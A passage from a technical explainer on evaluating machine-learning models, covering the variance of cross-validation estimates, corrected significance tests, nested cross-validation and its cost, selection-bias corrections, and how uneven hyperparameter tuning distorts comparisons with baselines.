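$$\frac{1}{n}\sigma^2 + \frac{m-1}{n}\,\omega + \frac{n-m}{n}\,\gamma .$$

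The usual formula keeps only the first term and omits the covariances. Each covariance may be tiny, but there are so many pairs that their sum can still matter. With 1,000 examples, a correlation of 0.001 between every pair of errors nearly doubles the variance.

Bates and colleagues describe a case with 90 examples and 1,000 features, only four of which affected the outcome. The usual 90% intervals should have missed the true error 10% of the time but missed it 31% of the time. The formula underestimated the variance by a factor of 2.65, so the intervals needed to be about 1.6 times as wide. The problem shrinks with more data. For linear regression with 20 features, the usual intervals were unreliable until there were about 400 examples.

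They propose a way to measure the missing uncertainty. They set one fold aside, cross-validate on the rest, and compare the result with the average error on the held-out fold. The squared difference, averaged over many rounds, contains both the error of the cross-validation estimate and the sampling error of the held-out fold. Subtracting the sampling error, which is easy to estimate, leaves the error of the cross-validation estimate. They call this nested cross-validation, but unlike the usual procedure of that name, it involves no tuning. In a simulation like the one above, the method cut the miss rate from 28% to 13%. But they used 200 random divisions into ten folds, and their algorithm as written trains 100 models for each division, or 20,000 in all.

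### No unbiased estimate of the variance

Estimating the variance from the errors of a single cross-validation would take much less computation. Bengio and Grandvalet proved that no formula for doing so is unbiased for every possible distribution of the data.

The proof is short. They first show that an unbiased formula would have to be a weighted sum of products $e_i e_j$. Let $a$ be the total weight on squares $e_i^2$, $b$ the total weight on pairs from the same fold, and $c$ the total weight on pairs from different folds. If $\mu$ is the true average error, the formula's expected value is

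$$a(\sigma^2+\mu^2) + b(\omega+\mu^2) + c(\gamma+\mu^2).$$

To match the variance for all values of $\sigma^2$, $\omega$ and $\gamma$, the weights must be $a = 1/n$, $b = (m-1)/n$ and $c = (n-m)/n$, which add up to 1. But the variance does not contain $\mu^2$, and $\mu^2$ cancels only if the weights add up to 0.

The difficulty is that bad luck shared by the whole dataset raises all the errors together, and we can't distinguish this from a worse method using only one dataset. The theorem also covers leave-one-out cross-validation and comparisons between two methods, in which case $e_i$ is the difference between their errors on example $i$.

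This doesn't rule out estimates that are good enough in practice. Bates and colleagues cite proofs that some intervals become accurate in large samples if the learning algorithm is stable, meaning that small changes in the training data barely change its predictions. It is unclear how far those results apply to small datasets. Bengio and Grandvalet found that the covariance between folds added substantially to the variance of a linear regression on small samples. When they added outliers, it stayed about as large as $\sigma^2$ even with 20 examples per parameter.

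### A correction for overlapping data

The best-known workaround comes from Nadeau and Bengio (2003), in *Inference for the Generalization Error*. They considered $J$ random splits of one dataset, each of which gives a difference $d_j$ between two methods. Suppose every $d_j$ has variance $v$ and every pair has correlation $\rho$. Then the average $\bar d$ and the sample variance $S^2$ of the differences satisfy

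$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar d) = v\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{J}\right), \qquad \mathbb{E}[S^2] = v(1-\rho).$$

The correlation does damage twice. It makes the average more variable, and it makes the differences look more alike than they would be on separate datasets. Putting the two formulas together gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar d) = \left(\frac{1}{J}+\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\right)\mathbb{E}[S^2].$$

An ordinary t-test uses only $1/J$. The second term depends on $\rho$, which the data don't reveal, so Nadeau and Bengio substitute a deliberately simple guess. If a model's loss on an example didn't depend on which training set it had seen, two splits would be correlated only because their test sets overlap, and $\rho$ would equal the fraction of the data used for testing. The factor then becomes

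$$\frac{1}{J}+\frac{n_{\text{test}}}{n_{\text{train}}}.$$

With ten random 90/10 splits, it rises from 0.10 to 0.10 + 0.11 = 0.21, which increases the standard error by 45%.

That can easily reverse the conclusion of a comparison. Suppose method A beats method B by an average of 0.5 points over ten such splits, and the ten differences have a standard deviation of 0.6 points.

| | Ordinary t-test | Corrected t-test |
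|---|---|---|
| Standard error, points | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| t statistic | 2.64 | 1.81 |
| p-value | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| 95% interval, points | 0.07 to 0.93 | −0.12 to 1.12 |

The lead is significant at the 5% level before the correction and not after it.

The guess for $\rho$ works best for methods whose fitted models change little from one training set to the next. Nadeau and Bengio warn that decision trees and nearest-neighbour methods can change a lot. Scores from different splits may then be more strongly correlated than the guess assumes, making even the corrected standard error too small. The guess also assumes that test sets overlap at random. In k-fold cross-validation they don't overlap at all, so the correction is a rule of thumb there.

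### More repeats, same cases

Researchers often repeat k-fold cross-validation, randomly assigning the examples to new folds each time. Averaging over the repeats reduces the noise from any one lucky or unlucky split. Nadeau and Bengio compare the scores from one dataset to draws from a hat that contains the score for every possible split. More draws bring the average closer to the average of everything in the hat, but they can't show how much the scores would change with a different sample of patients.

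In the formula for $\mathrm{Var}(\bar d)$, adding repeats shrinks the term $(1-\rho)/J$ but not $\rho$. In the invented comparison, the corrected standard error would fall from 0.28 points with ten splits to 0.21 with 100, but never below 0.20. The uncorrected one would fall to 0.06 with 100 splits and 0.02 with 1,000, because it treats each split as if it contained new patients.

If A's lead stayed at 0.5 points over 100 splits, it would be significant under the corrected test, with a p-value of about 0.02. Averaging over more splits legitimately reduces the noise they add, but the result depends heavily on the guessed correlation, which accounts for more than nine tenths of the estimated variance at 100 splits.

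### False positives in published comparisons

Zeng, Li and colleagues measured how often the ordinary tests give false positives in *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning* (May 2026). To create pairs of methods that were equally good by construction, they drew a sample from a large dataset, made two copies, and shuffled the same fraction of labels in each, chosen independently. They then trained the same algorithm on both copies and tested both models on the original labels. Any significant difference between the models was therefore a false positive.

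They did this in 420 scenarios, using data on handwritten digits, brain scans, forest types and metabolic networks, with sample sizes from 100 to 2,000. A test at the 5% level should give a false positive at most 5% of the time. After one run of 10-fold cross-validation, the paired t-test and its rank-based version, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, gave false positives about 19% of the time. With 30 repeats, the rate was 77%, and it kept climbing towards 100% with more repeats.

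The test's false positive rate must rise as cross-validation is repeated on the same dataset. Two equally good methods will almost never score exactly the same on a finite dataset, and with enough repeats even a small difference specific to that dataset becomes statistically significant.

Entering every example into the test separately, instead of one average per fold, produced more false positives. On the metabolic data, the false-positive rate after a single run rose from 24% to 38%. Rates also varied between datasets, and the paired t-test's rate on the forest data was 13%. The 19% figure is therefore an average over these scenarios and won't apply to every study.

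Zeng and colleagues also surveyed biomedical papers from journals with an impact factor of at least 15. Of 1,875 that compared models, 54% did not clearly report any test or confidence interval for the comparison. Of the 210 that described a test on cross-validation results clearly enough to assess, 204 (97%) used one that assumes independent folds. The share was no lower in journals with stricter policies or in papers that shared their data and code. Zeng and colleagues stress that this doesn't mean 97% of the findings are wrong, because a large difference would survive a stricter test.

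The corrected t-test did much better in the simulations, but its false-positive rate was still significantly above 5% in 19% of the scenarios with five folds and 44% of those with ten. The rate stayed at 5% under a second way of simulating the data, so the test's reliability depends on how accurate the guess for $\rho$ is in each case. The test also fails if researchers average the folds within each repeat before running it, because those averages are more strongly correlated than the correction assumes.

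Zeng and colleagues' SHARP test estimates the correlation instead of guessing it. The test randomly divides the dataset into two halves, runs cross-validation separately inside each half, and records the difference between the two methods in each. It then repeats this with new halves. Two halves from the same division share no examples, so the spread between their results reflects the full variance. Results from different divisions do share examples, so their spread is smaller, and the test estimates the correlation from how much smaller it is.

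SHARP kept false positives near 5% in nearly all scenarios. On average, it also detected real differences 28 percentage points more often than Dietterich's older test, which uses five repeats of 2-fold cross-validation. Its drawback is that it compares the methods on half the data. If method B needs a lot of data to overtake method A, SHARP may favour A because it compares them at a smaller sample size than anyone intends to use. For small datasets, Zeng and colleagues regard the corrected t-test as a reasonable substitute.

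### Tests without assumptions

All these methods assume something about how much a learning algorithm's results vary with its training data. In *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance*, Luo and Barber (2024) studied tests that make no such assumptions and treat the algorithm as a black box, which can be run on any data but whose inner workings are unknown. They proved that no such test can reveal much about the algorithm's average performance at a given training size unless the total number of examples is many times that size.

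For example, suppose an algorithm works well on four fifths of training sets of 9,000 images and fails badly on the rest. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, the engineers would need 14 independent training sets, or 126,000 images. With 10,000 images, they have enough for only one. The ten training sets in 10-fold cross-validation overlap so much that the algorithm may well work on all of them or fail on all of them.

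Assuming that the algorithm is stable doesn't remove the limit, unless the assumed stability is so strong that the fitted model barely depends on its training data. Luo and Barber found similar limits for comparisons between algorithms. Evaluating one fitted model is much easier, because a reasonably large set of unused examples is enough, no matter how unstable the algorithm that produced the model is.

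## How can a tuned system be scored without selection bias?

If the engineers use the same cross-validation folds to choose among 50 configurations and to score the winner, the score is too high for the same reason as under protocol A. They can avoid the bias by repeating the whole search without the examples used for scoring. They can also estimate the bias and subtract it, or report a confidence bound that allows for the selection. These are alternatives to protocol B, in which they score the winner once on an untouched test set.

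### Nested cross-validation, step by step

Nested cross-validation puts one cross-validation inside another. The inner one chooses a configuration, and the outer one scores the choice. With 10,000 images, ten outer folds and five inner folds, the engineers would do the following:

1. Deal the images into ten outer folds of 1,000 and set fold 1 aside.
2. Deal the remaining 9,000 images into five inner folds of 1,800.
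3. Cross-validate each of the 50 configurations on these five folds.
4. Take the configuration with the highest score and retrain it on all 9,000 images.
5. Score that model once on fold 1.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for each of the other nine outer folds, starting the search afresh every time.
7. Average the ten scores.

The best inner score in step 4 is inflated, but the engineers use it only to choose a configuration. Each outer score comes from a small run of protocol B.

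Let $D_{-k}$ be the data outside fold $k$, $T(D_{-k},\lambda)$ the model that configuration $\lambda$ produces from those data, and $\mathrm{acc}_k$ accuracy on fold $k$. With $K$ equal folds, the flat and nested scores are

$$\max_\lambda \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} \mathrm{acc}_k\big(T(D_{-k},\lambda)\big) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} \mathrm{acc}_k\big(T(D_{-k},\hat\lambda(D_{-k}))\big),$$

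where $\hat\lambda(D_{-k})$ is the configuration that the search picks without seeing fold $k$. The flat score takes a maximum over results that include every fold. Tsamardinos and colleagues describe the nested version as ordinary cross-validation of a larger learning algorithm, one whose training includes its own search.

Everything that learns from the data belongs inside the loop. Baygin and colleagues list preprocessing choices, feature selection, hyperparameters, decision thresholds and even the choice of model family. As *RobustModelMaker* (2026) points out, selecting features or filling in missing values beforehand would leak information from the held-out fold. Researchers who classified tissue samples by gene activity met this problem early. *Correcting for selection bias via cross-validation in the classification of microarray data* (2008) selects the genes again on each training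 subset and calls the result external cross-validation. (The name is confusing, because Cawley and Talbot use "external" for the biased version, which tunes once on all the data.)

Software can't detect that a step was wrongly run before the loop. The R software project tidymodels warns in its guide to nested resampling that the loop doesn't repeat such a step and that nothing in the results will show the mistake. The guide cites Vabalas and colleagues (2019), who found that selecting features outside the loop biased the score more than tuning outside it.

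Nesting also can't correct for unrepresentative patients, wrong labels or an outer split that puts one patient's images in both the training and test sets, as Baygin and colleagues note. The inner folds should keep each patient's images together too. If only the inner folds separate them, the search may favour configurations that recognise individual patients, but the outer score will reflect any resulting drop in performance on new patients.

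### Ten winners and one final model

The ten searches may pick ten different configurations. As with ordinary cross-validation, the engineers discard all ten models. They then run the same search on all 10,000 images and train a model with the best configuration on all of them. The nested score estimates how well this procedure works with 9,000 training images.

A worked example from tidymodels shows that the final model can have different settings from every model used to compute the score. The example uses a random forest to predict the fuel economy of 32 cars, with six candidate settings and five folds in each loop. The selected number of features to consider at each split of a tree was eight in three outer folds and five in the other two. In the final search, on all 32 cars, it was two.

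The nested estimate of the typical error was 2.49 miles per gallon, and tidymodels recommends reporting it for the final model because the same procedure produced that model. The disagreement between folds means only that the data don't determine the best number of features, so one shouldn't read much into the chosen value.

The final search's best score was an error of 2.58, slightly worse than the nested estimate. Flat scores are optimistic on average, but on a dataset this small, a single flat score can be better or worse than the nested one. The five outer errors ranged from 1.23 to 3.69.

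### The cost of nesting

With ten outer folds, five inner folds and 50 configurations, the nested score takes $10 \times 5 \times 50 = 2{,}500$ fits for tuning and 10 refits of the winners. Flat 5-fold cross-validation takes 250 fits and one refit. The nested run doesn't produce a final model, so engineers who want to ship one also have to run the flat search, which brings the total to 2,761 fits, eleven times as many as the flat search alone.

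More inner folds make it more expensive. Tsamardinos and colleagues count the fits when both loops use the same $K$ folds, with one fold left out of each inner loop. For $C$ configurations, the total, including the final model, is

$$K^2C + K + 1.$$

Nested cross-validation with ten folds and 50 configurations takes 5,011 fits, compared with 501 for flat 10-fold cross-validation. The ten outer searches are independent, so a team with enough machines can run them in parallel.

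### Is nesting excessive?

The extra computation doesn't help the engineers tune a single algorithm, because the final search is the same flat search they would have run anyway. It might help them choose between algorithms. If flat scores overstate the performance of boosted trees more than that of random forests, the engineers could choose the wrong algorithm by comparing those scores.

Wainer and Cawley (2018), in *Nested cross-validation when selecting classifiers is overzealous for most practical applications*, tested how often this matters. Cawley also co-wrote the study that measured how flat tuning can distort comparisons between algorithms. They made six random half-and-half splits of each of 115 two-class datasets. On the training half, they ranked 12 algorithms by flat 5-fold cross-validation and by nested cross-validation with five folds in each loop. They then trained the algorithm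 each method ranked first on the training half, using hyperparameters from the flat search in both cases, and tested it on the other half.

The comparison was run for all 12 algorithms and separately for the three that did best overall, which were random forests, support vector machines with a radial kernel, and gradient-boosted trees.

| | Best three algorithms | All 12 algorithms |
|---|---|---|
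| Flat and nested chose the same algorithm | 71% | 62% |
| Agreement expected if choosing at random | 33% | 8% |
| Same choice, datasets with at least 2,000 examples | 80% | 71% |

When the choices differed, the difference in test accuracy was usually small. Wainer and Cawley called it irrelevant if it was smaller than the nested score's error, which is the gap between that score and the accuracy on the other half. They used the smaller of the two chosen algorithms' gaps as the threshold. On average, the difference in accuracy was 0.4 points below this threshold.

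This is a fairly lenient test, because the nested score can be several points off on a small dataset. Averaging the six splits of each dataset also let gains and losses cancel out. When Wainer and Cawley compared the splits one by one, the margin shrank to 0.1 or 0.2 points, though it was still statistically significant. The choice of algorithm did matter by the same standard. Always using random forests gave differences that exceeded the threshold by 1.1 points on average.

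So flat cross-validation seems good enough for picking an algorithm, though Wainer and Cawley note that the algorithms they tested had only one to three hyperparameters. They are less confident about comparing algorithms with very different numbers of hyperparameters. As an example, they cite Cawley and Talbot's classifier with a separate width for every feature, which looked better under flat tuning but was often worse.

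They also limit their advice to people who need one good classifier for one problem. A scientist who wants to show that one algorithm beats another can't rely on flat scores. Across the 115 datasets, gradient-boosted trees had the best average rank by flat score but the third best by nested score, while random forests moved from third to first. The boosted trees had one more hyperparameter than the random forests, which may have made their flat scores more optimistic.

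The flat score is still not safe to report. Wainer and Cawley agree that it is biased upwards, and argue only that the bias seldom changes which algorithm wins. Even nested scores become biased when a report gives only the highest of 12 algorithms' scores, because that last choice has not been scored in an outer loop. Choosing the algorithm in the inner loop as well avoids this bias. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes* (2026) does this with a large number of candidate pipelines, choosing among them on five inner folds and scoring each choice on an outer fold.

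### When the two scores barely differ

Nesting sometimes makes almost no difference to the reported number either. A tidymodels tutorial tunes one hyperparameter of a support vector machine, with 11 candidate values, on 100 simulated examples. The flat estimate of the error was 2.63, the nested estimate was 2.68, and the model's error on 100,000 new examples was 2.70. The nested estimate was closer, but it took 13,750 tuning fits instead of 550, and the errors on its 50 outer test sets ranged from 1.7 to 4.2. There were few candidates and one value was clearly near the best, so luck could have little effect on the result.

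*Stability Regularized Cross-Validation* (Cory-Wright, 2025) found a much larger difference on 13 real regression datasets. For a method that selects a small set of features, the winning model's error in flat cross-validation was 12.3% below its error on test data. With an outer loop, the estimate was 5.8% above the test error. For decision trees, the estimate went from 10.3% too low to 0.2% too high. The procedure with the outer loop also favoured models that change little when the training data change, so the outer loop may not explain all of the improvement.

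Nesting is usually unnecessary when the dataset is large and the search is small. The tidymodels guide cites Wilimitis and Walsh (2023), who found that nesting added computation but no benefit on 41,121 hospital visits. But having many examples isn't always enough. Vabalas and colleagues, also cited there, still found non-nested scores better than chance on 1,000 examples of pure noise.

Measuring the optimism from tuning requires comparing the nested cross-validation score with the best standard cross-validation score from the same search. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of language models to predict whether an answer was correct. They report a ROC-AUC of 0.905 with nested cross-validation and 0.910 with standard cross-validation for one model, and 0.788 and 0.761 for another, and conclude that tuning did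 not inflate their results. But the nested procedure tuned the number of dimensions, while the standard scores came from a fixed setting of eight. The comparison therefore shows only that tuning did about as well as the fixed setting for one model and slightly better for the other.

### A correction from the folds themselves

A flat search produces a score for every configuration on every fold. Tibshirani and Tibshirani (2009), in *A bias correction for the minimum error rate in cross-validation*, use these scores to estimate the bias without training anything new. Let $e_k(\lambda)$ be the error of configuration $\lambda$ on fold $k$, and $\hat\lambda$ the overall winner. They treat each fold as a small dataset of its own and ask how much better its own favourite looks there than the overall winner does:

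$$\widehat{\mathrm{bias}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[e_k(\hat\lambda) - \min_\lambda e_k(\lambda)\Big].$$

They add this to the winner's flat error. If the same configuration wins on every fold, the correction is zero.

They tested the correction on gene activity from 128 tissue samples, 40 of them from tumours of the central nervous system. They tuned a classifier on half the samples by 10-fold cross-validation. The best setting had a flat cross-validation error of 4.7%, but its error on the other half was 8%. The correction added 2.7 points, giving a corrected error of 7.4%. Over 100 repeats, the corrected error averaged 7.3% and the test error 7.8%.

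The correction works less well for some other classifiers. The table shows results on data with 40 samples, 1,000 features and no signal, where the true error is 50%.

| Classifier | Folds | Flat error | Corrected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrunken centroids | 10 | 38.4% | 51.1% |
| Linear support vector machine | 10 | 47.5% | 49.8% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 10 | 43.2% | 55.2% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 5 | 42.5% | 51.1% |
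| Nearest neighbours | 10 | 43.0% | 57.7% |
| Nearest neighbours | 5 | 43.0% | 52.4% |

Tibshirani and Tibshirani suggest that folds of only four samples make such flexible classifiers behave erratically. The square-root rule offers a simpler explanation. Suppose all configurations are equally good, and luck lowers the winner's error by $b$ on the full data. Each fold has only $1/K$ of the examples, so luck lowers the best error on a single fold by about $\sqrt{K}\,b$. The correction then averages

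$$\sqrt{K}\,b - b = (\sqrt{K}-1)\,b,$$

which is 2.2 times the true bias with ten folds and 1.2 times with five. For nearest neighbours, the correction was 2.1 times too large with ten folds and 1.3 times too large with five. The calculation doesn't fit shrunken centroids, where the correction was nearly right even with ten folds.

The method fails with leave-one-out cross-validation. Each fold holds one example, and in a large search some configuration will almost always get it right. The minimum error in every fold is then zero, so the corrected error is double the flat error. In an example from Tsamardinos and colleagues, the method would raise a flat error of 70% to 140%.

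The correction can also never be negative, so it raises the error estimate even when the flat error needs no adjustment. On 40 samples with a real signal, the support vector machine had a flat error of 14.2% and a true error of 13.8%, but the correction raised the estimate to 15.7%.

### Resampling the stored predictions

Tsamardinos and colleagues keep the idea of reusing the flat search but avoid working with single folds. Their method needs a table with one row per example and one column per configuration. Each cell holds the prediction that the configuration made for that example when the example was in the test fold. For the blood-cell engineers, the table would have 10,000 rows and 50 columns. The method then works like this:

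1. Draw 10,000 rows at random with replacement. About 63% of the images will appear at least once.
2. Find the configuration with the highest accuracy on the drawn rows.
3. Compute that configuration's accuracy on the rows that were not drawn, about 3,700 of them.
4. Repeat this several hundred times or more, and average the accuracies from step 3.

In each resample, the method picks a winner on one set of images and scores it on others, so luck on the first set can't inflate the winner's score. The method repeats only the selection, which takes little computation because it involves no training. The engineers ship the same model as they would after an ordinary flat search.

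Tsamardinos and colleagues compared the methods on simulated predictions, with 20 to 1,000 examples and 50 to 2,000 configurations. In the settings they report, where the configurations averaged 60% accuracy, the flat score was up to 17 points too high and nested cross-validation was almost unbiased. The bootstrap estimates were lower than the nested ones by 1.3 points on average and by at most 3.4 points, with 20 examples. One likely reason is that each resample contains only 63% of the distinct examples, so the configuration chosen from it tends to be slightly worse than the one chosen from the full data. The fold-based correction was too optimistic with 20 or 40 examples and too pessimistic with more, and Tsamardinos and colleagues advise against it.

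They also ran 610 configurations on samples of 20 to 500 examples from nine real datasets, training more than 135 million models in all. The nested and bootstrap scores both had low bias, though with 40 examples, nested cross-validation overstated the ROC-AUC by about 3 points on two of the datasets. The bootstrap estimate was usually a little too low, but it was too high on two datasets at some sample sizes.

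The middle 95% of the resampled accuracies also gives a 95% confidence interval. These intervals were too wide with 20 examples and better with 100. With 500 examples, the true performance was mostly above the upper limit on two datasets, because the estimates there were too low.

The saved computation can go into a better search. For 50 configurations, ten repeats of 10-fold cross-validation take about 5,000 fits, the same as nested cross-validation with ten outer and nine inner folds. But with repeats, every fit is used to choose the final configuration. With 40 or more examples, repeated cross-validation gave better final models than nested cross-validation on most of the datasets, with similar bias in the scores.

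Tsamardinos and colleagues also use the stored predictions to shorten the search. After each fold, they resample the predictions collected so far and drop any configuration that does worse than the current leader in more than 99% of resamples. With 500 examples, this typically reduced the number of fits to between a half and a fifth of the original, and lowered performance by at most 1.4%. With 100 examples or fewer, the loss reached 9% in one case, because the method dropped most configurations after only a few predictions. They recommend collecting at least 50 predictions before dropping any configuration.

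The bootstrap method has two limits that nested cross-validation doesn't share. First, each column of the table mixes predictions from several models, so for ROC-AUC the models' scores have to be on the same scale. Second, the method repeats the choice among configurations but not the search that proposed them. If a Bayesian optimiser tried configuration 40 because configuration 12 had scored well by chance, both columns stay in the table in every resample. Nested cross-validation reruns the optimiser without the held-out fold, so it also accounts for this adaptation.

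### Several finalists on one test set

Under Protocol B, the engineers must choose one model before they use the test set. If ten models are nearly tied on the validation data, they may discard the best one. Rink and Brannath (2022), in *Post-Selection Confidence Bounds for Prediction Performance*, test several of the top validation models, choose the one with the best test score, and lower its confidence bound to correct for the selection.

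Let $\theta_i$ be the true performance of finalist $i$ and $L_i$ its lower bound. Rink and Brannath require all the bounds to hold together:

$$\Pr\big(\theta_i < L_i \text{ for any } i\big) \le \alpha.$$

If all the bounds hold, so does the winner's, no matter how the engineers chose it.

The Šidák correction is a standard way to meet this condition. It gives each of $m$ bounds an error rate of $1-(1-\alpha)^{1/m}$. For ten finalists and $\alpha = 5\%$, each rate is about 0.5%. If the best finalist labels 90% of 1,000 test images correctly, its lower bound is 87.6%, compared with 88.4% for a model chosen in advance. The correction is exact if the finalists' mistakes are independent and stricter than necessary if they make mostly the same mistakes.

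Rink and Brannath's method measures how similar the finalists are. It resamples the test examples thousands of times and recomputes every finalist's score each time. It then converts each score to a percentile of that finalist's own results and records the highest percentile in each resample. Near-copies of one model score high on the same resamples, so the highest percentile is not much more extreme than it would be for one model, and the adjustment is small.

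To turn this into a bound, the method gives more weight to test examples that the winner got wrong, which lowers its accuracy on the reweighted data. The bound is the accuracy at which the observed score would be just surprising enough, after adjusting for the number and similarity of finalists. The method requires no more training, but it fails if the winner gets every test example right, because reweighting then doesn't change its accuracy.

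They tried the method on 698 breast tissue samples and kept 175 of them for testing. The table shows 95% lower bounds for the winner's accuracy, which was 96.0% on the test set in every case.

| Finalists | Rink and Brannath's bound | Same kind of bound with the Šidák correction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.9% (no adjustment needed) | 92.9% |
| 6 | 92.8% | 91.3% |
| 12 | 92.0% | 90.7% |

Here the extra finalists didn't produce a higher test score, but testing six of them lowered the bound by only 0.1 points. In simulations with test sets of 50 to 150 examples, testing several finalists and choosing among them gave slightly better models than testing only one, and the bounds were reliable. The advantage shrank with more data.

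The method corrects only the bound. The winner's 96.0% is still optimistic because it is the best of several test scores, so a team that uses the method should put the bound in its abstract.

The bound also doesn't depend on how far ahead the winner is. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) proposes intervals that adjust less when fewer candidates are close to the winner, and that approach the ordinary interval as the winner's lead grows.

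### Compared with one untouched test set

The table compares the options for a search over 50 configurations with 5-fold tuning. The fits include the final model, and nested cross-validation uses ten outer folds.

| Method | Model fits | What the result describes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One untouched test set | 251 | The fitted model | Imprecise if the test set is small |
| Nested cross-validation | 2,761 | The tuning procedure | Computation |
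| Fold-based correction | 251 | The tuning procedure | Too large when folds are small |
| Bootstrap correction | 251 | The tuning procedure | Somewhat pessimistic on small samples |
| Bound for ten finalists | 260 | The selected model | Doesn't correct the score itself |

With 10,000 images, few alternatives are better than the untouched test set. Holding out 1,000 images from training probably lowers accuracy only slightly, and the score is for the classifier that the company will ship. At 90% accuracy, the score's standard error is about one percentage point.

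With 100 images, a test set of 20 would have a standard error of 6.7 points. Nested cross-validation tests on all 100, which would reduce the standard error to 3 points if the errors were independent. The folds are dependent, so the real figure is probably higher, but it should still be well below 6.7. This is why nested cross-validation is most common in fields such as medicine, where data are scarce. The guide *Statistical analysis of high-dimensional biomedical data* recommends testing the selected model on an independent dataset, or using nested cross-validation if none is available.

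The difference between a model and the procedure that selected it also matters more in small samples. *Does a Developed Comorbidity Index Really Add Value?* (2026) concerns indices that summarise a patient's other illnesses in one number. It notes that a cross-validation interval describes the selection procedure's average result, whereas doctors will use the one published index. The paper develops a bootstrap for that index, although in its simulations the index's performance and the procedure's average were so close that a well-calibrated cross-validation interval covered both.

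The method that removes the most bias doesn't always give the most accurate score. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) simulated 100 leaderboards on which the true score of every model was known. The top model's score was about 1.4 points too high on average. Splitting the sample, using some questions to pick the leader and others to score it, reduced this bias to 0.06 points. A bootstrap correction that draws fewer questions than the benchmark contains reduced it to 0.21 points. But the bootstrap-corrected scores were closer to the truth in a typical run, because the split-sample scores varied more. Someone who needs a single estimate might therefore prefer the bootstrap correction, despite its slightly larger bias.

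Unlike the other methods, an untouched test set works for any kind of search, including one that nobody recorded. Nested cross-validation can repeat only the steps that a program can carry out. If an engineer spent a month looking at misclassified images and redesigning the preprocessing, nobody can repeat that work inside each outer fold. The bootstrap can't account for abandoned configurations if the team deleted their predictions. If engineers change the list of configurations after a disappointing nested score and rerun the procedure, they are selecting on the outer folds too.

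A team with enough data can use both a held-out test set and nested cross-validation. The tidymodels guide suggests setting the test set aside at the start, running nested cross-validation on the rest, and scoring the final model on the test set once.

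## How can the amount of search be reported alongside the score?

A score from an untouched test set is unbiased however long the search was, but comparing two such scores can still mislead if one method was tuned more than the other. Suppose a team tries 50 configurations of its new method and two of the baseline, and the methods are equally good: for each, the configurations' true accuracies have a mean of 88% and a standard deviation of one point. Even if the validation scores were free of noise, the best of 50 would average about 90.3% and the best of two about 88.6%.

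The 1.7-point lead is real, so a new test set would confirm it, unlike a lead that came from picking the best of many noisy scores. But the search produced the lead, and a reader who doesn't know the two search budgets will attribute it to the method.

### Retuned baselines

In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) used the same automatic tuner on the LSTM, a recurrent network from 1997, and on two newer designs: the recurrent highway network and NAS, a design found by automated search. The table shows perplexity on the Penn Treebank. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, so lower is better. All the models have 24 to 28 million parameters.

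| Model | Published result | After retuning |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| NAS | 64.0 | 59.7 |

The LSTM went from last to first. Melis and colleagues can't rule out that their setup favoured it, but think it more likely that the highway network gained little because its inventors had already tuned it heavily, which is almost unavoidable when developing a new model. Their own comparison wasn't perfectly equal either, because they tried LSTMs with one, two and four layers but only one depth for each other model. The one-layer LSTM scored 59.5, a tie with NAS because they regard gaps below 1.0 as unreliable.

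In *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) did the same for metric learning, which trains a network to place similar images close together. Many papers had claimed to more than double the accuracy of the contrastive loss, a training objective from 2006. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim gave each of 14 methods 50 rounds of Bayesian optimisation with cross-validation, then tested each method's best settings on classes not used in the tuning. On bird photographs, the contrastive loss found a correct nearest neighbour for 68.1% of images, the highest figure of any method. On cars and retail products, it was three to four points behind the best method.

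Weak tuning only partly explains the earlier claims. Some papers had used a stronger network for the new method than for its competitors, and most had tuned on the test set. Many also copied poor baseline figures from older papers instead of rerunning them. Some of these figures seem to come from a 2016 implementation that set one hyperparameter of the triplet loss, another classic method, to 1, when the best value is usually around 0.1.

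The problem has persisted in research on LoRA, a popular way to fine-tune a language model by training small added matrices while leaving the original weights alone. Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Matters*, surveyed 64 papers on LoRA variants and found that 46 presented results at a fixed learning rate. They then tuned plain LoRA and nine variants over wide ranges, and the best scores differed by only 1–2%. On one set of mathematics tasks, all ten methods were within 0.84 points of each other, although the best learning rates for plain LoRA and a variant called PiSSA differed by a factor of ten.

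A fixed learning rate can decide which method wins. In *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026), the variant LoRA-GA scored 64.1% on school mathematics problems at a learning rate of one millionth, while plain LoRA scored 52.8%. LoRA-GA starts with gradients about 100 times as large, so it can learn at rates that are too low for plain LoRA. But across all eight learning rates tested, plain LoRA's best score was higher than that of most variants.

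Lee and colleagues compared methods by their peak accuracy on evaluation data, so their scores are probably slightly optimistic. This optimism is unlikely to explain why the methods scored so close together, since Fregonara and colleagues found that rankings mostly stay the same when every model gets the same tuning on the test data.

A new method can keep some of its advantage over a well-tuned baseline. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tuned ten alternatives to AdamW, the standard algorithm for updating a language model's weights. Earlier papers had claimed that such alternatives train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. In one widely copied recipe, tuning AdamW's learning rate alone made training up to twice as fast. No alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW, and the speedup shrank to 1.1 times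 for models with 1.2 billion parameters.

Careful retuning doesn't always settle how optimisers rank, though. A parallel benchmark ranked two other optimisers above Muon, which was one of the fastest in the study by Wen and colleagues. They attribute most of the disagreement to batch size, and note that the other team also used lower learning rates in its larger experiments.

### The expected best score for a given budget

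Rerunning every baseline takes a lot of compute, but a team can report how its own result depended on the amount of search without extra training runs. In *Show Your Work* (2019), Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues proposed plotting the expected best validation score against the search budget, which is now called a tuning curve. *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* (2018) had already proposed reporting the expected best of $n$ runs.

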